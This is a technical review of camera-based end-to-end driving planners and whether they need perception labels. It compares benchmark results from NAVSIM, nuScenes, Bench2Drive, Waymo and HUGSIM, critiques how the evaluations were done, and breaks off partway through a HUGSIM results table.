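For each candidate path, the scorer predicts six grades taken from NAVSIM's score, including whether the path causes a collision and whether it leaves the drivable area. A weighted combination of these grades determines the ranking, and engineers can change the weights after training. When Kirby and colleagues shifted the weights towards safety for NAVSIM's harder test, the planner became more cautious and made less progress.

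The scorer receives the scene tokens and the points of each path, but not the internal vector that produced the path, and its errors don't feed back into the path decoder. This separation raised the PDMS, which was 84.7 when one decoder both proposed and scored paths, 86.8 with two connected decoders, and 90.0 with two separate ones. Predicting one overall grade instead of six lowered the score to 88.2, probably because the overall formula is harder to learn than its parts.

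All 64 candidates still share the same 64 tokens. A pedestrian 40 m away covers only a few patches and may be lost in compression. If so, the scorer cannot distinguish a path that leads towards the pedestrian from one that doesn't.

### Reading the image along each path

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, tackle this by keeping the patch vectors. GGDriver divides each camera image into a grid of 4 × 4 blocks and computes one coarse token per block, which again makes 64 scene tokens. Each of the decoder's four layers then works in three steps:

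1. It predicts a preliminary path for every candidate from the coarse tokens.
2. It lays a corridor 3 m wide along each path and calculates which image blocks the corridor runs through.
3. It gives each candidate the full-resolution patches from those blocks only, and predicts the path again.

The second step is pure geometry. At regular intervals along the path, GGDriver places six points: at the left edge, centre and right edge of the corridor, each on the ground and 1 m above it. For a path position (x, y) with heading θ, the point at sideways offset δ and height z is

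(x − δ sin θ, y + δ cos θ, z).

The camera's calibration converts this point into a pixel. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the ground 20 m ahead and 1.5 m to the left appears 1,000 × 1.5 / 20 = 75 pixels left of the image centre and 75 pixels below it. The point 1 m higher appears 25 pixels below the centre, at the level of the standing car's bodywork. A block belongs to the corridor if at least one such point falls inside it. On average, a corridor covers 8.4 of the 64 blocks.

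GGDriver extends short paths along their final heading. Otherwise, a car waiting at a crossing would get only the patches just in front of its bonnet, not those where a pedestrian might be walking.

No part of the network learns where to look. Sun and colleagues considered training a selector for this, but without labels, the only available training target is the projected path itself.

The scorer repeats the corridor calculation for the final paths. A candidate that passes the standing car on the left therefore brings with it a detailed view of the neighbouring lane. To find out what this contributes, Sun and colleagues varied which patches each candidate receives, and where:

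| Patches supplied | Patches per candidate (Waymo data) | Waymo rater feedback score | NAVSIM PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.87 | 88.2 |
| Along the path, to the decoder only | 2,500 | 7.93 | 90.4 |
| Along the path, to the scorer only | 2,500 | 8.02 | 92.6 |
| Along the path, to both | 2,500 | 8.07 | 94.2 |
| Random blocks, to both | 2,500 | 7.71 | 83.2 |
| All blocks, to both | 19,000 | 7.98 | 90.2 |

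The version with random blocks has as many parameters as the full GGDriver and does as much computing, so neither explains the gain. It even does worse than the version without patches. The version with all blocks has everything the full GGDriver has and more, yet it scores four points lower on NAVSIM. Sun and colleagues attribute this to every candidate receiving the same information again, which obscures the differences between them. On Waymo's data the gap is only 0.09, from one training run of each version, and I would not be surprised if a repeat closed it.

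The patches along the path mostly help the planner stay on the road. They raise the drivable-area grade from 93.0 to 99.0 and the collision grade, which had less room to improve, from 98.4 to 98.9. On navhard, GGDriver's 48.6 is barely above DrivoR's 48.3, and in the second stage, which uses displaced synthetic views, GGDriver loses points on collisions and time to collision. Adding the corridor step to DrivoR raises its navhard score to 50.9. The same step also improves DiffusionDrive, a planner that learns from perception labels, by 2.0 points on the ordinary test, so its benefit doesn't depend on leaving the labels out.

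Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate gets information only through the coarse tokens about anything off its path, such as a cyclist about to come out of a side road or the police officer from the earlier example, standing at the edge of the junction. An engineer can print the list of selected blocks for every path, but the list is not a perception output, because it follows from the shape of the path and contains nothing about what the network found in those blocks.

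### Learning from the next images

A recorded drive also contains a training signal that DrivoR and GGDriver leave unused, namely the images that come next. LAW, which Li and colleagues first published in June 2024, is the origin of the method that several later planners use. Its perception-free version summarises each camera image in one vector and plans a path from these vectors. A second network, called a latent world model, takes the vectors and the planned path and predicts what the vectors will be at the next frame. Once the encoder has processed the real next frame, training can compare the two:

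L = ‖W − W*‖₁ + ‖v̂ₜ₊₁ − vₜ₊₁‖²

W is the planned path, W* is the driven path, and v̂ₜ₊₁ and vₜ₊₁ are the predicted and actual vectors. The formula leaves out the averaging.

Predicting the next features could teach a network something about objects. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away is 90 pixels wide. If that car is standing still and the ego car drives 5 m closer, the width grows to 120 pixels. If it is moving ahead at the same speed as the ego car, the width stays at 90. The network can predict the next features well only if its current features reflect that something is there, roughly how far away it is, and whether it is moving.

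The encoder could also bring the second term to zero without learning anything useful. If it produced the same features for every image, the prediction would always be right. In LAW the first term discourages this, because identical features would lead to identical paths.

Li and Cui followed in September 2024 with SSR, in a paper originally titled *Does End-to-End Autonomous Driving Really Need Perception Tasks?* SSR arranges its features in a top-down grid of 100 × 100 cells. Each of its 16 scene tokens is a weighted average over the grid, with learned weights that depend on the navigation command. SSR predicts the next grid by adjusting the tokens for the planned motion and rebuilding the whole grid from them. It then compares this prediction with the grid computed from the next images. Comparing the tokens directly would be unreliable because they may emphasize different regions from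 one frame to the next.

In Li and Cui's ablation on nuScenes, the prediction improved results only slightly. A version with neither the tokens nor the prediction had an average collision rate of 0.43%. Adding the tokens reduced it to 0.20%, and adding the prediction as well reduced it to 0.15%. The test has about 6,000 cases, so the last reduction amounts to roughly three of them. The average L2 error hardly changed, from 0.76 m with neither component to 0.75 m in the other two versions.

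*ReDrive* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea, with three stages of training. The first stage takes V-JEPA 2, an encoder that learned from unlabelled video, and trains it further on driving videos by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict their features. The second stage trains the encoder together with a planner and a future predictor, which predicts the features of the next four frames from the last four. This predictor receives the path the human drove, whereas the predictors in LAW and SSR receive the planned path. The target features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, a common way to keep the encoder from producing the same features for every input.

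In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the encoder and the predictor, feed the planner's own paths into the predictor, and adjust the planner until the predicted future resembles the recorded one. This resembles imitation because the recorded future followed from the human's path. A safe path around the other side of the standing car leads to different views, so it counts as an error. While driving, ReDrive runs only the encoder and the planner.

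ReDrive's ablations again show a modest gain. V-JEPA 2 with a planner, trained by imitation alone, already reaches a PDMS of 88.9. Adding the extra driving videos raises the score to 89.2, future prediction raises it to 89.9, and the third stage raises it to 90.2.

Zhu and colleagues also froze the encoder after the second stage and trained a new planner on it. That planner scored 90.2, compared with 86.7 for a planner on an encoder trained only on the videos. The second stage clearly improved the features, but it included imitation as well as prediction, and prediction added only 0.7 points in the direct comparison.

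### What pretraining brings

Imitation and future prediction don't account for most of what these planners can do. Kirby and colleagues trained DrivoR from three starting points. Its PDMS was 70.1 with a randomly initialized encoder, 87.5 with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k (a large collection of everyday images that people had sorted into categories), and 90.0 with DINOv2. A small network that receives the ego status but no images scores 65.6 on the ordinary test set.

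About 100,000 driving scenes were evidently not enough for this network to learn perception from scratch, although the comparison may be slightly unfair because ten passes through the data give a randomly initialized encoder little time to catch up. The perceptual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, which doesn't require labels. DINOv2 was pretrained without any and did better than the encoder pretrained on human-labeled categories.

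The kind of pretraining matters too. Zhu and colleagues compared encoders of similar size after giving them the same further training on driving data. The encoder pretrained on video scored 89.9, while DINOv2 scored 84.4. Their planner has no scorer, which may be why DINOv2 does much worse in it than in DrivoR.

### Grades calculated from boxes

DrivoR's scorer learns from an oracle, a program with access to the true scene. For each training scene, the human driver supplies one path, while the oracle simulates all 64 candidates and gives each one six grades, 384 in total.

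Those grades contain a lot of geometric information. Suppose four candidates pass the standing car with their centre lines 0, 1.5, 2 and 3 m from its own. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, the first two candidates collide and the others don't. The collision grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which locates the car's side to within half a metre. Grades for the drivable area locate the kerb in the same way. The grades don't contain the object's class, or any information about objects that no candidate comes near.

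The scorer also inherits the gaps in the oracle's list. If a fallen branch has no box, a path over it gets full marks for avoiding collisions and probably better marks for progress than a path around it. The path decoder may well learn to propose the safer path from the human driver's detour, but the scorer then learns from the grades to reject it.

Even the "true" positions come partly from perception software. NAVSIM's recordings come from nuPlan, whose three-dimensional annotations were generated automatically, as Zhu and colleagues mention in their appendix. So DrivoR learned from grades that the oracle computed using a network's object labels.

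Kirby and colleagues acknowledge that DrivoR relies on "scoring annotations", and Sun and colleagues explain that the benchmark's own code computes their targets on NAVSIM. In GGDriver's version for Waymo's dataset, the scorer instead learns from human experts' ratings of whole paths, which takes human labeling but no bounding boxes.

### Labels from a detector

UAD learns about objects more directly, by predicting which sectors around the car contain them. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* uses 90 sectors of 4° each and creates the labels with the detector GroundingDINO. The software projects points around the car into the images and marks those that land inside one of the detector's boxes. A stationary car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away spans about 5°, so it overlaps two or three sectors.

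The paper calls this approach "unsupervised", which a footnote defines as using no manual annotation in the target task or domain. The approach meets this definition because the human labels used to train GroundingDINO come from other domains, such as the everyday photographs in the COCO dataset.

Adding the sector task to imitation learning cuts UAD's average L2 error on nuScenes from 3.18 m to 1.00 m and its collision rate from 2.43% to 0.71%, but a large part of this improvement probably reflects how poorly the imitation-only baseline had learned. Li and Cui's version of SSR without tokens or future prediction also learned by imitation alone, and its error on the same test, calculated by the same convention, was 0.76 m. That is lower than the complete UAD's 0.90 m, although the two networks differ in other ways.

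### A teacher that receives the objects directly

*TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the autonomous-vehicle software company Applied Intuition, does without the human driver instead. Its planner first learns to drive in a simulator that has no images. Each simulated car receives numbers describing the lanes, the traffic lights, and the position, speed, size and type of its neighbours. One network controls all the cars and learns by trial and error, with rewards when a car reaches its destination and penalties for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. In 96 hours of training on 16 graphics processors, the cars covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres.

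This network becomes the teacher for one that uses cameras. The student keeps the teacher's decision-making part but replaces the parts that took in lanes and neighbours with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and small trainable adapters that must turn images into features the decision-making part can use.

Training needs pairs of a real camera image and a list of the objects and lanes present at the same moment. The teacher processes the list and the student processes the image. One loss compares the probabilities they assign to 12 possible actions. If the teacher puts braking at 80% and holding speed at 20%, the student has to match both figures, so it also learns how clear-cut the situation is. The other loss compares relations between scenes, so when the teacher's features for two scenes are similar, the student's should be too. In HUGSIM, the student scored 0.574 with both losses and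 0.434 with the action loss alone.

The simulated teacher chooses one action at a time, so Xiong and colleagues train a second teacher to output whole paths, using the paths the first one went on to drive. For NAVSIM, the second teacher generates 16 paths per scene and keeps the one that does best against a simple forecast, in which other road users start from their true positions and hold their speed and direction. The student learns to produce the chosen path in one attempt.

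The resulting camera-based planner is trained without imitating human driving, although its closed-loop version still uses the end of the recorded drive as its goal. Xiong and colleagues state that the method retains perception labels, which they consider cheap because software can generate them, so it is not perception-free in the sense used here. About 1.83 million of its training images come with labeled objects and lanes from nuPlan.

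The labels also limit what the planner learns to respond to. Xiong and colleagues concede that imitation remains useful for brake lights and hand signals, since the teacher's list has no entry for them. Suppose the police officer waves the car through a red light. The teacher receives a red light and a pedestrian but not the gesture, so it chooses the same action whatever the officer signals. The student's image includes the gesture, but its training rewards it for ignoring it. The student therefore inherits the omissions in the teacher's list, even though it doesn't output a list of objects itself.

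### How far "label-free" is accurate

| Planner | Training signal besides the driven path | Where perception labels enter | Is "label-free" accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW (perception-free version) and SSR | Features of the next frame | Nowhere on nuScenes; in CARLA, through the expert they imitate | Yes, for real recordings |
| ReDrive | Unlabelled video and future features | Nowhere in training | Yes |
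| GGDriver on Waymo's data | Experts' ratings of paths | Nowhere, but people rate the paths | Yes, as far as objects and lanes are concerned |
| DrivoR, and GGDriver on NAVSIM | Grades for every candidate path | In the boxes and maps behind the grades | Only for what the network has to output |
| UAD | Objects per sector | In the detector's output, and in the human labels behind the detector | No; it only avoids new manual labels |
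| TerraTransfer++ | A teacher's actions, features and paths | In the objects and lanes paired with each image | No; "demonstration-free" is the accurate term |

If a team changes its cameras, ReDrive can learn from the new recordings as they are. UAD needs a detector that works on the new images, which is usually easy to arrange. DrivoR can learn to propose paths straight away, but its scorer can't be trained on the new scenes until software or people have produced boxes and a map for each one. TerraTransfer++ needs the same labels before its student can learn anything from the new images.

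## Whether driving gets worse on standard tests

The first evidence that a planner might not need perception came from nuScenes, and most of it was misleading. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no images, only 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, which detects objects and maps the road. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

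Some of that success came from the inputs. Researchers who use nuScenes derive the command from the recording. The command is "left" if the car moves more than 2 m to the left in the next three seconds, so it reveals part of the path the network has to predict. The published version of the network was also trained on data that leaked some of the true paths. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, fixed the leak and also removed the past positions. They scored the resulting network, Ego-MLP, and several camera-based planners with the same program. They also counted how often a plan hits the kerb, which the usual metrics ignore.

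| Planner | Receives ego status? | L2 error | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed, no cameras | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| BEV-Planner, no perception labels | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
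| BEV-Planner, no perception labels | No | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |

Ego-MLP performs as well as the full VAD and UniAD systems on the two usual metrics, and both systems perform far worse than Ego-MLP without ego status. Driving straight at the current speed gives a lower L2 error than either system achieves from images alone.

### Why nuScenes allowed it

Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the nuScenes data as straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually right. The collision metric is also too coarse to distinguish between good planners. Zhai and colleagues found that it counted about 2% of the human drives as collisions, although nobody had hit anything, because it divides the ground into half-metre cells. With an error that large, a gap of 0.05 percentage points between two planners means little.

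VAD shows how heavily a planner can rely on ego status even when it has perception outputs. When Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blank ones, its detection and mapping scores dropped to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, VAD still had usable boxes and lanes, but its path followed the false speed and the error rose to 3.19 m.

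So the early results show that a planner hardly needed to see its surroundings to do well on the test. They don't show that a planner can do without perception outputs. A planner without those outputs still processes images, whereas Ego-MLP, which Zhai and colleagues call an "impractical toy" though it is their own network, has no perception at all.

The difference appears when the car has to turn. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Zhai and colleagues' network in *PARA-Drive* and tested it on the 686 moments in nuScenes where the command was something other than to go straight. Three seconds ahead, the rebuilt network's planned path hit something in 3.62% of these cases (about 25), compared with 0.73% (about five) for UniAD.

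BEV-Planner, a simple baseline built by Li and colleagues, is a perception-free planner that uses images but learns only from the driven path. Without ego status, it beats UniAD and VAD on L2 error and collisions but hits the kerb more than twice as often as UniAD. The kerb result weakens the case against perception labels that the other two measures seem to support.

Li and colleagues then used labels to train BEV-Planner to draw a map as well. Compared with a version that had the same starting weights but no map task, kerb hits fell from 3.71% to 2.60%, but L2 error rose from 0.52 to 0.96 m and collisions from 0.42% to 0.89%. In turns, the planner with the map task had a collision rate of 0.78%, compared with 2.25% for the original BEV-Planner. On straight roads, its rate was higher than the original's, at 0.91% compared with 0.40%. Turns make up only 13% of the test, so the labels appear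 harmful overall even though they helped in turns, where the driving was harder.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Before these benchmarks existed, *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) tested whether explicit outputs help by training agents to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One agent received only a small camera image. Another also received maps of depth, object classes, motion and surface colour, taken from the game engine. Both trained on 100 routes and then drove 40 routes in parts of the game world they had never visited. Any damage to the car on those 40 routes counted as failure.

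The image-only agent and the agent with the extra maps performed almost equally well on the training routes. In new areas, the agent with the extra maps did better, even with a tenth as much training. The depth and object-class maps helped most. Longer training didn't let the image-only agent catch up, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its memorising the training areas.

They also tried maps that a small network predicted from the same camera image, and these still helped. Such maps can't contain anything about the scene that the image lacks, by the data-processing inequality, so they must have helped by making the task easier to learn from limited data. The image-only agent had learned its visual features from the driving task alone. A pretrained encoder could supply much of the same help, so the maps might add less to an agent that uses one today.

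In the more detailed study that led to PARA-Drive, Weng and colleagues removed UniAD's connections one by one and measured the effect on nuScenes, using a stricter collision check with finer cells and the car's true orientation. They first scored VAD and UniAD by the same procedure. VAD's L2 error rose from the published 0.72 m to 0.91 m and UniAD's fell from 1.03 m to 0.95 m, so most of the apparent gap came from differences in scoring.

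UniAD's final correction step uses predicted occupancy and accounts for other road users but not the edge of the road. When Weng and colleagues removed it, L2 error fell from 0.83 to 0.74 m and collisions fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. They explain that the step is not used in training and tends to produce zigzags near objects. Li and colleagues, who counted collisions differently, found that the step reduced them from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb hits from 1.72% to 7.83%.

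Weng and colleagues also tested the planner without the top-down grid of features that represents the general scene. Instead, they gave it input from a single module, either the module's finished output or the vectors used to compute it.

| Module | Planner reads the output | Planner reads the vectors behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Object motion | 0.97% collisions, 1.10 m | 0.14% collisions, 0.54 m |
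| Map | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

With the feature grid, the planner had a collision rate of 0.13% and an error of 0.53 m. It did almost as well with the vectors behind the object boxes, but much worse with the boxes themselves. This directly supports the argument that a fixed list of outputs loses information the planner needs, at least for lists like UniAD's.

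Driving did get worse when labels were removed from training. Weng and colleagues removed one training task at a time from a version whose planner read only the feature grid. Without occupancy prediction, the collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, and the share of planned points off the road rose from 0.32% to 4.19%. Removing motion prediction had a similar effect. Removing the map task didn't worsen collisions or L2 error, but the path left its lane in 3.03% of cases instead of 1.20%. The occupancy and motion tasks were partly interchangeable, since removing the occupancy task did no harm if the planner could also read the motion vectors.

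The final PARA-Drive network therefore learns all the tasks. Switching off their modules on the road can't alter the planned path, since the planner doesn't use their outputs, and it makes the network 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. *DriveTransformer* (2025) objects that open-loop tests like these can't reflect actual planning ability, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They also never removed all the tasks at once, so they didn't test a perception-free planner.

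### Copying a vision model instead of learning from labels

In October 2026, Zhang, Tian and colleagues did test one in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who experimented on DrivoR's tokens.) Their method, ViRA, trains a planner's encoder to organise its features like those of a large pretrained vision model, which stays frozen. Both models receive the same images, and two extra losses compare their features.

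The more heavily weighted loss compares spatial relations. For each location in the image, the vision model's features give a set of weights over all locations, which add up to 1 and express how strongly each is related to the first. The planner's feature for the same location gives a second set. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

D = Σⱼ aⱼ · ln(aⱼ / bⱼ),

where aⱼ is the vision model's weight for location j and bⱼ the planner's. Take a location on the back of the standing car. Suppose the vision model puts 0.7 of its weight on the rest of the car, 0.2 on the road beneath it and 0.1 elsewhere, while the planner has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.59 − 0.08 − 0.14 = 0.37, and training pushes it towards zero. The planner thus learns that those patches of metal belong together, without anyone having drawn a box around them.

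The other loss, with a tenth of the weight, condenses each network's features into one vector per scene. It trains the planner's vector to be closer to the vision model's vector for the same scene than to those for other scenes in the training batch. The vision model and both losses are used only in training, so the planner in the car is no larger or slower than before.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to a camera-only TransFuser, whose auxiliary perception heads learn to detect vehicles and draw a top-down map. They trained it with and without the labels for those heads, and with five vision models as targets. DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images. SAM 3 learned to outline objects. VGGT, Depth Anything 3 and DVGT learned three-dimensional geometry, DVGT from driving data. The scores are EPDMS on navtest, NAVSIM's ordinary test set:

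| Vision model as target | With perception labels | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 | −1.0 |
| DVGT | 89.0 | 88.2 | −0.8 |
| VGGT | 89.3 | 87.6 | −1.7 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 89.1 | 87.2 | −1.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.8 | 89.1 | +0.3 |
| SAM 3 | 89.0 | 86.4 | −2.6 |
| Randomly initialised network | 82.0 | 80.1 | −1.9 |

Removing the labels barely changes the best score (89.3 to 89.1) but lowers the worst from 88.8 to 86.4. Alignment adds between 5.2 and 5.7 points with labels, and between 3.8 and 6.5 without them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perception labels mainly make up for a less suitable vision model. Copying the random network, which has learned nothing, makes the planner worse, which shows that the gain comes from what the vision models had learned.

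However, the "worst" scores with and without labels come from different models. DINOv3 is last with labels and first without them, while SAM 3 drops from the middle to last. Removing the labels lowers the score by an average of 1.3 points across the five models, slightly more than the 1.0 points that a TransFuser with no alignment loses. Alignment in general therefore doesn't replace the labels. In this experiment only alignment to DINOv3 did, and DINOv3 is the only one of the five targets that learned without annotations or measured geometry. SAM 3 was the poorest substitute, although it had learned to outline objects, which sounds closest to perception labels.

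The claim that the best score survives depends on that one row, and its component scores don't quite fit the total. According to those scores, 9.1% of the plans leave the drivable area. Each of those plans scores zero, so the rest would have to average 98.0, slightly above the 97.9 that human drivers get on the whole set. The same drivable-area figure appears for DVGT and for the random network, so a copying mistake in that column is more likely than a wrong total. Repeating the test with several training runs would still be useful, because Zhang and colleagues' tables give a single score per version.

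The comparison is also a limited test of the value of labels, because TransFuser learned almost nothing from them about where pedestrians are. With labels, the network's map reaches an overlap of 27 out of 100 with the true vehicles before alignment, but for pedestrians and static objects the overlap stays below 0.5 out of 100, whichever vision model the network copies. TransFuser's planner also doesn't take its predicted boxes or map as input, so the comparison can't show whether using them would help.

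Even so, the sizes are informative. A good vision model is worth about five points to TransFuser, and the labels about one.

### A planner without labels at 92.3

Zhang and colleagues used the DINOv3 result to build ViRA-Diffusion, a version of DiffusionDrive aligned with DINOv3 and trained without perception labels. DiffusionDrive is a planner that produces paths by gradually removing noise from rough candidates. ViRA-Diffusion scores 92.3 EPDMS on navtest, while aligned versions of DiffusionDrive that keep the labels score between 91.3 and 91.9, so removing the labels did no visible harm for this planner either.

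The comparison with other groups' planners is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues report that ViRA-Diffusion leads the next best planner, Discrete-WAM, by 1.9 points. But ViRA-Diffusion scores 98.2 for ego progress, and no rival scores above 91.1. Latent-WAM scores 87.7 for progress and is within a point of ViRA-Diffusion on every other component. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the weighted part of the score, so the 10.5-point gap in progress is worth roughly three points of EPDMS, which accounts for ViRA-Diffusion's whole lead over Latent-WAM.

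A planner could in principle make that much more progress, but elsewhere in their paper Zhang and colleagues give TransFuser 97.9 for progress even before any alignment. Their own runs seem to have measured progress differently from the papers that supplied the rivals' figures. If progress were measured on the rivals' scale, the score of 92.3 would be about 89. This doesn't affect the comparisons with and without labels, because progress is close to 98 in all of them.

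### Current standings

Perception-free planners have the higher published score on each benchmark below, though none of the gaps is as clear as the table suggests.

| Benchmark | Best without perception labels | Best with them |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 1 (PDMS) | GGDriver, 94.2 | DriveSuprim, 93.5, or GoalFlow, 90.3 |
| NAVSIM version 2, navtest (EPDMS) | ViRA-Diffusion, 92.3; ReDrive, 90.8 | Aligned DiffusionDrive, 91.9 |
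| Bench2Drive (Driving Score) | GGDriver, 72.2 | DriveTransformer, 63.5 |
| Waymo (rater feedback score) | GGDriver, 8.11 | DrivePI, 7.52 |

The first row has two candidates because researchers classify DriveSuprim differently. Zhu and colleagues list it as perception-based, while Sun and colleagues discuss it among perception-free and scoring-based planners. They also give it different totals, 89.9 and 93.5, from identical component scores. The component scores fit 93.5 much better. GGDriver is only partly label-free on NAVSIM, since its scorer learns from grades that the benchmark computes from boxes.

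On Bench2Drive, the only closed-loop test of the four, GGDriver completes 45% of its routes without infractions, while UniAD completes 16%. GGDriver does best at merging and overtaking and worst at giving way, a weakness a safety assessor would notice before the average. DriveAdapter, which learned from an expert with access to the true scene, scores 64.2. The newest system Sun and colleagues compare with GGDriver is DriveTransformer, from early 2025, so the comparison doesn't establish which system leads at the end of 2026.

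The Waymo row provides the least evidence about perception outputs. Most of the systems it compares with GGDriver are planners built on vision-language models, and the closest, DriveMA, scores 8.08. DrivePI does perception, prediction and planning in one vision-language model, but it also differs from GGDriver in almost every other respect.

### Why leaderboard gaps don't isolate perception outputs

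Two planners on a leaderboard, unlike the versions compared in an ablation, usually differ in their encoder, cameras, training data and method of choosing a path, and several of these matter more than perception labels do. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a small, older encoder with DINOv3 in their version of RAP, a perception-free planner that ranks paths from a fixed set, its EPDMS rose 11 points, from 72.8 to 83.8. Labels improved TransFuser's score by about one point. DiffusionDrive and UniAD also have older encoders, while GGDriver and ReDrive have modern pretrained ones. The original RAP, which scored 93.8 on NAVSIM version 1, used ten times as much training data as GGDriver.

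Another large difference between planners is whether they rank candidate paths with a learned scorer. On navhard, the harder NAVSIM set, every camera-based planner above 45 in the comparisons by Sun and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues does so. The highest, DrivoR with GGDriver's corridor step, scores 50.9. DiffusionDrive, which learns from labels but has no such scorer, reaches 35.8 after alignment. This gap does not show that labels do harm, because ReDrive, which has neither labels nor a scorer, gets 34.4.

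The same plans can get different scores depending on the version of the evaluator. *WA-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes an older and a newer NAVSIM version 2 evaluator, because the older one did not recalculate the total after excusing violations that the human driver had also committed. Published tables seem to mix scores from the two. In Zhu and colleagues' table, DiffusionDrive and Latent-WAM differ by at most 1.4 points on any component, yet their totals are 84.5 and 89.3.

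Teams also differ in which version of a trained network they report. Sun and colleagues use the final version for their Waymo validation runs. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports the best complete evaluation within each run, separately for navtest and navhard, which favours whichever version happened to suit the test. Scores can also depend on the computer used. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) collects reports of this from NAVSIM users, including one who got a PDMS of zero on one accelerator and a reasonable score on another.

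## Whether planners stay robust in unfamiliar scenes and with degraded sensors

Most of the scores so far come from scenes that resemble the planners' training recordings. Elsewhere, a planner faces four separate demands, and it can meet one while failing the others:

1. Recovering from its own errors, for example when the car is half a metre off its line and at a slight angle.
2. Handling rare hazards, such as an oncoming car in the wrong lane.
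3. Driving in new places and with new image styles, such as another city, another make of camera or a simulator's rendering.
4. Driving with degraded or altered sensors. This covers fog, glare, dirt on the lens and failed or displaced cameras, as well as images that somebody has manipulated.

The second stage of navhard mainly tests recovery. NeuroNCAP, a simulator of imminent collisions, tests rare hazards. HUGSIM tests the first three demands together, because it renders its images, puts other cars in the way and lets the planner's errors accumulate. A low HUGSIM score is worrying, but it doesn't show which demand the planner failed. Most evidence on degraded sensors comes from corrupting recorded images and repeating an open-loop test.

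### Ahead on navhard, far behind on HUGSIM

In their study of copying vision models, Zhang and colleagues also used navhard and HUGSIM to test three planners trained only on NAVSIM's recordings. The table includes the versions whose encoders they aligned with the vision model DVGT.

| Planner | Perception labels in training? | navhard (EPDMS) | HUGSIM (HD-Score) | HUGSIM route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
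| TransFuser | Yes | 27.6 | 22.1 | 36.4% |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.6% |
| RAP, reimplemented | No | 32.8 | 7.3 | 8.7% |
| TransFuser, aligned | Yes | 31.7 | 24.8 | 39.5% |
| DiffusionDrive, aligned | Yes | 35.8 | 28.6 | 43.3% |
| RAP, reimplemented and aligned | No | 49.2 | 10.3 | 12.4% |

The perception-free planner ranks first on navhard but last, by a wide margin, on HUGSIM. The effect of alignment also differs between the two benchmarks, adding 16.4 points to RAP's navhard score but only 3.0 to its HUGSIM score.

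Much of RAP's lead on navhard comes from its ability to recover from displaced positions. In the first stage, which uses real scenes, its collision score is 89.4, below TransFuser's 96.4. In the second stage, where the planner has to continue from displaced views, RAP scores 90.6 and TransFuser 82.6. TransFuser also scores higher for driving in the right direction in the first stage, and RAP does in the second.

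On HUGSIM, RAP fails even in the easy tier, which has no inserted cars. It completes 11.8% of the route, while TransFuser completes 66.8%. Its HD-Score is 10.6, close to its completion rate, so it drove well for the short distance it covered. These results fit a planner that barely moves or soon leaves its route better than one that overlooks other cars. The aligned RAP also drives too cautiously on navhard, with a second-stage progress grade of 69.3, compared with 97.0 for the aligned TransFuser.

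TransFuser and RAP differ in too many other ways to attribute the HUGSIM result to the missing perception labels. TransFuser computes a single path, while RAP ranks a fixed set of paths. RAP has four cameras instead of three, plans five seconds ahead instead of four, and trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues also left out the original RAP's data augmentation, which added synthetic views from positions the human driver never took. Such views are meant to prepare a planner for closed-loop driving, so their absence could explain much of the result.

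Zhang and colleagues trained TransFuser with and without the labels. Comparing the two versions would isolate the labels' effect, but they report this comparison only on navtest, where the labels raised the score by one point.

### The HUGSIM standings

Other planners don't collapse as RAP does. *WA-JEPA*, which presents a planner that learned from driving video without perception labels, tests several published planners on the same 436 HUGSIM scenarios, and the table lists the results by tier. LTF is the camera-only version of TransFuser. The last column is a recalculation that weights each tier by its number of scenarios, as *DriveWLA* (2026) and *Latent-WAM++* (2026) do.

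| Planner | Perception labels in training? | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean of tiers | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | No | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
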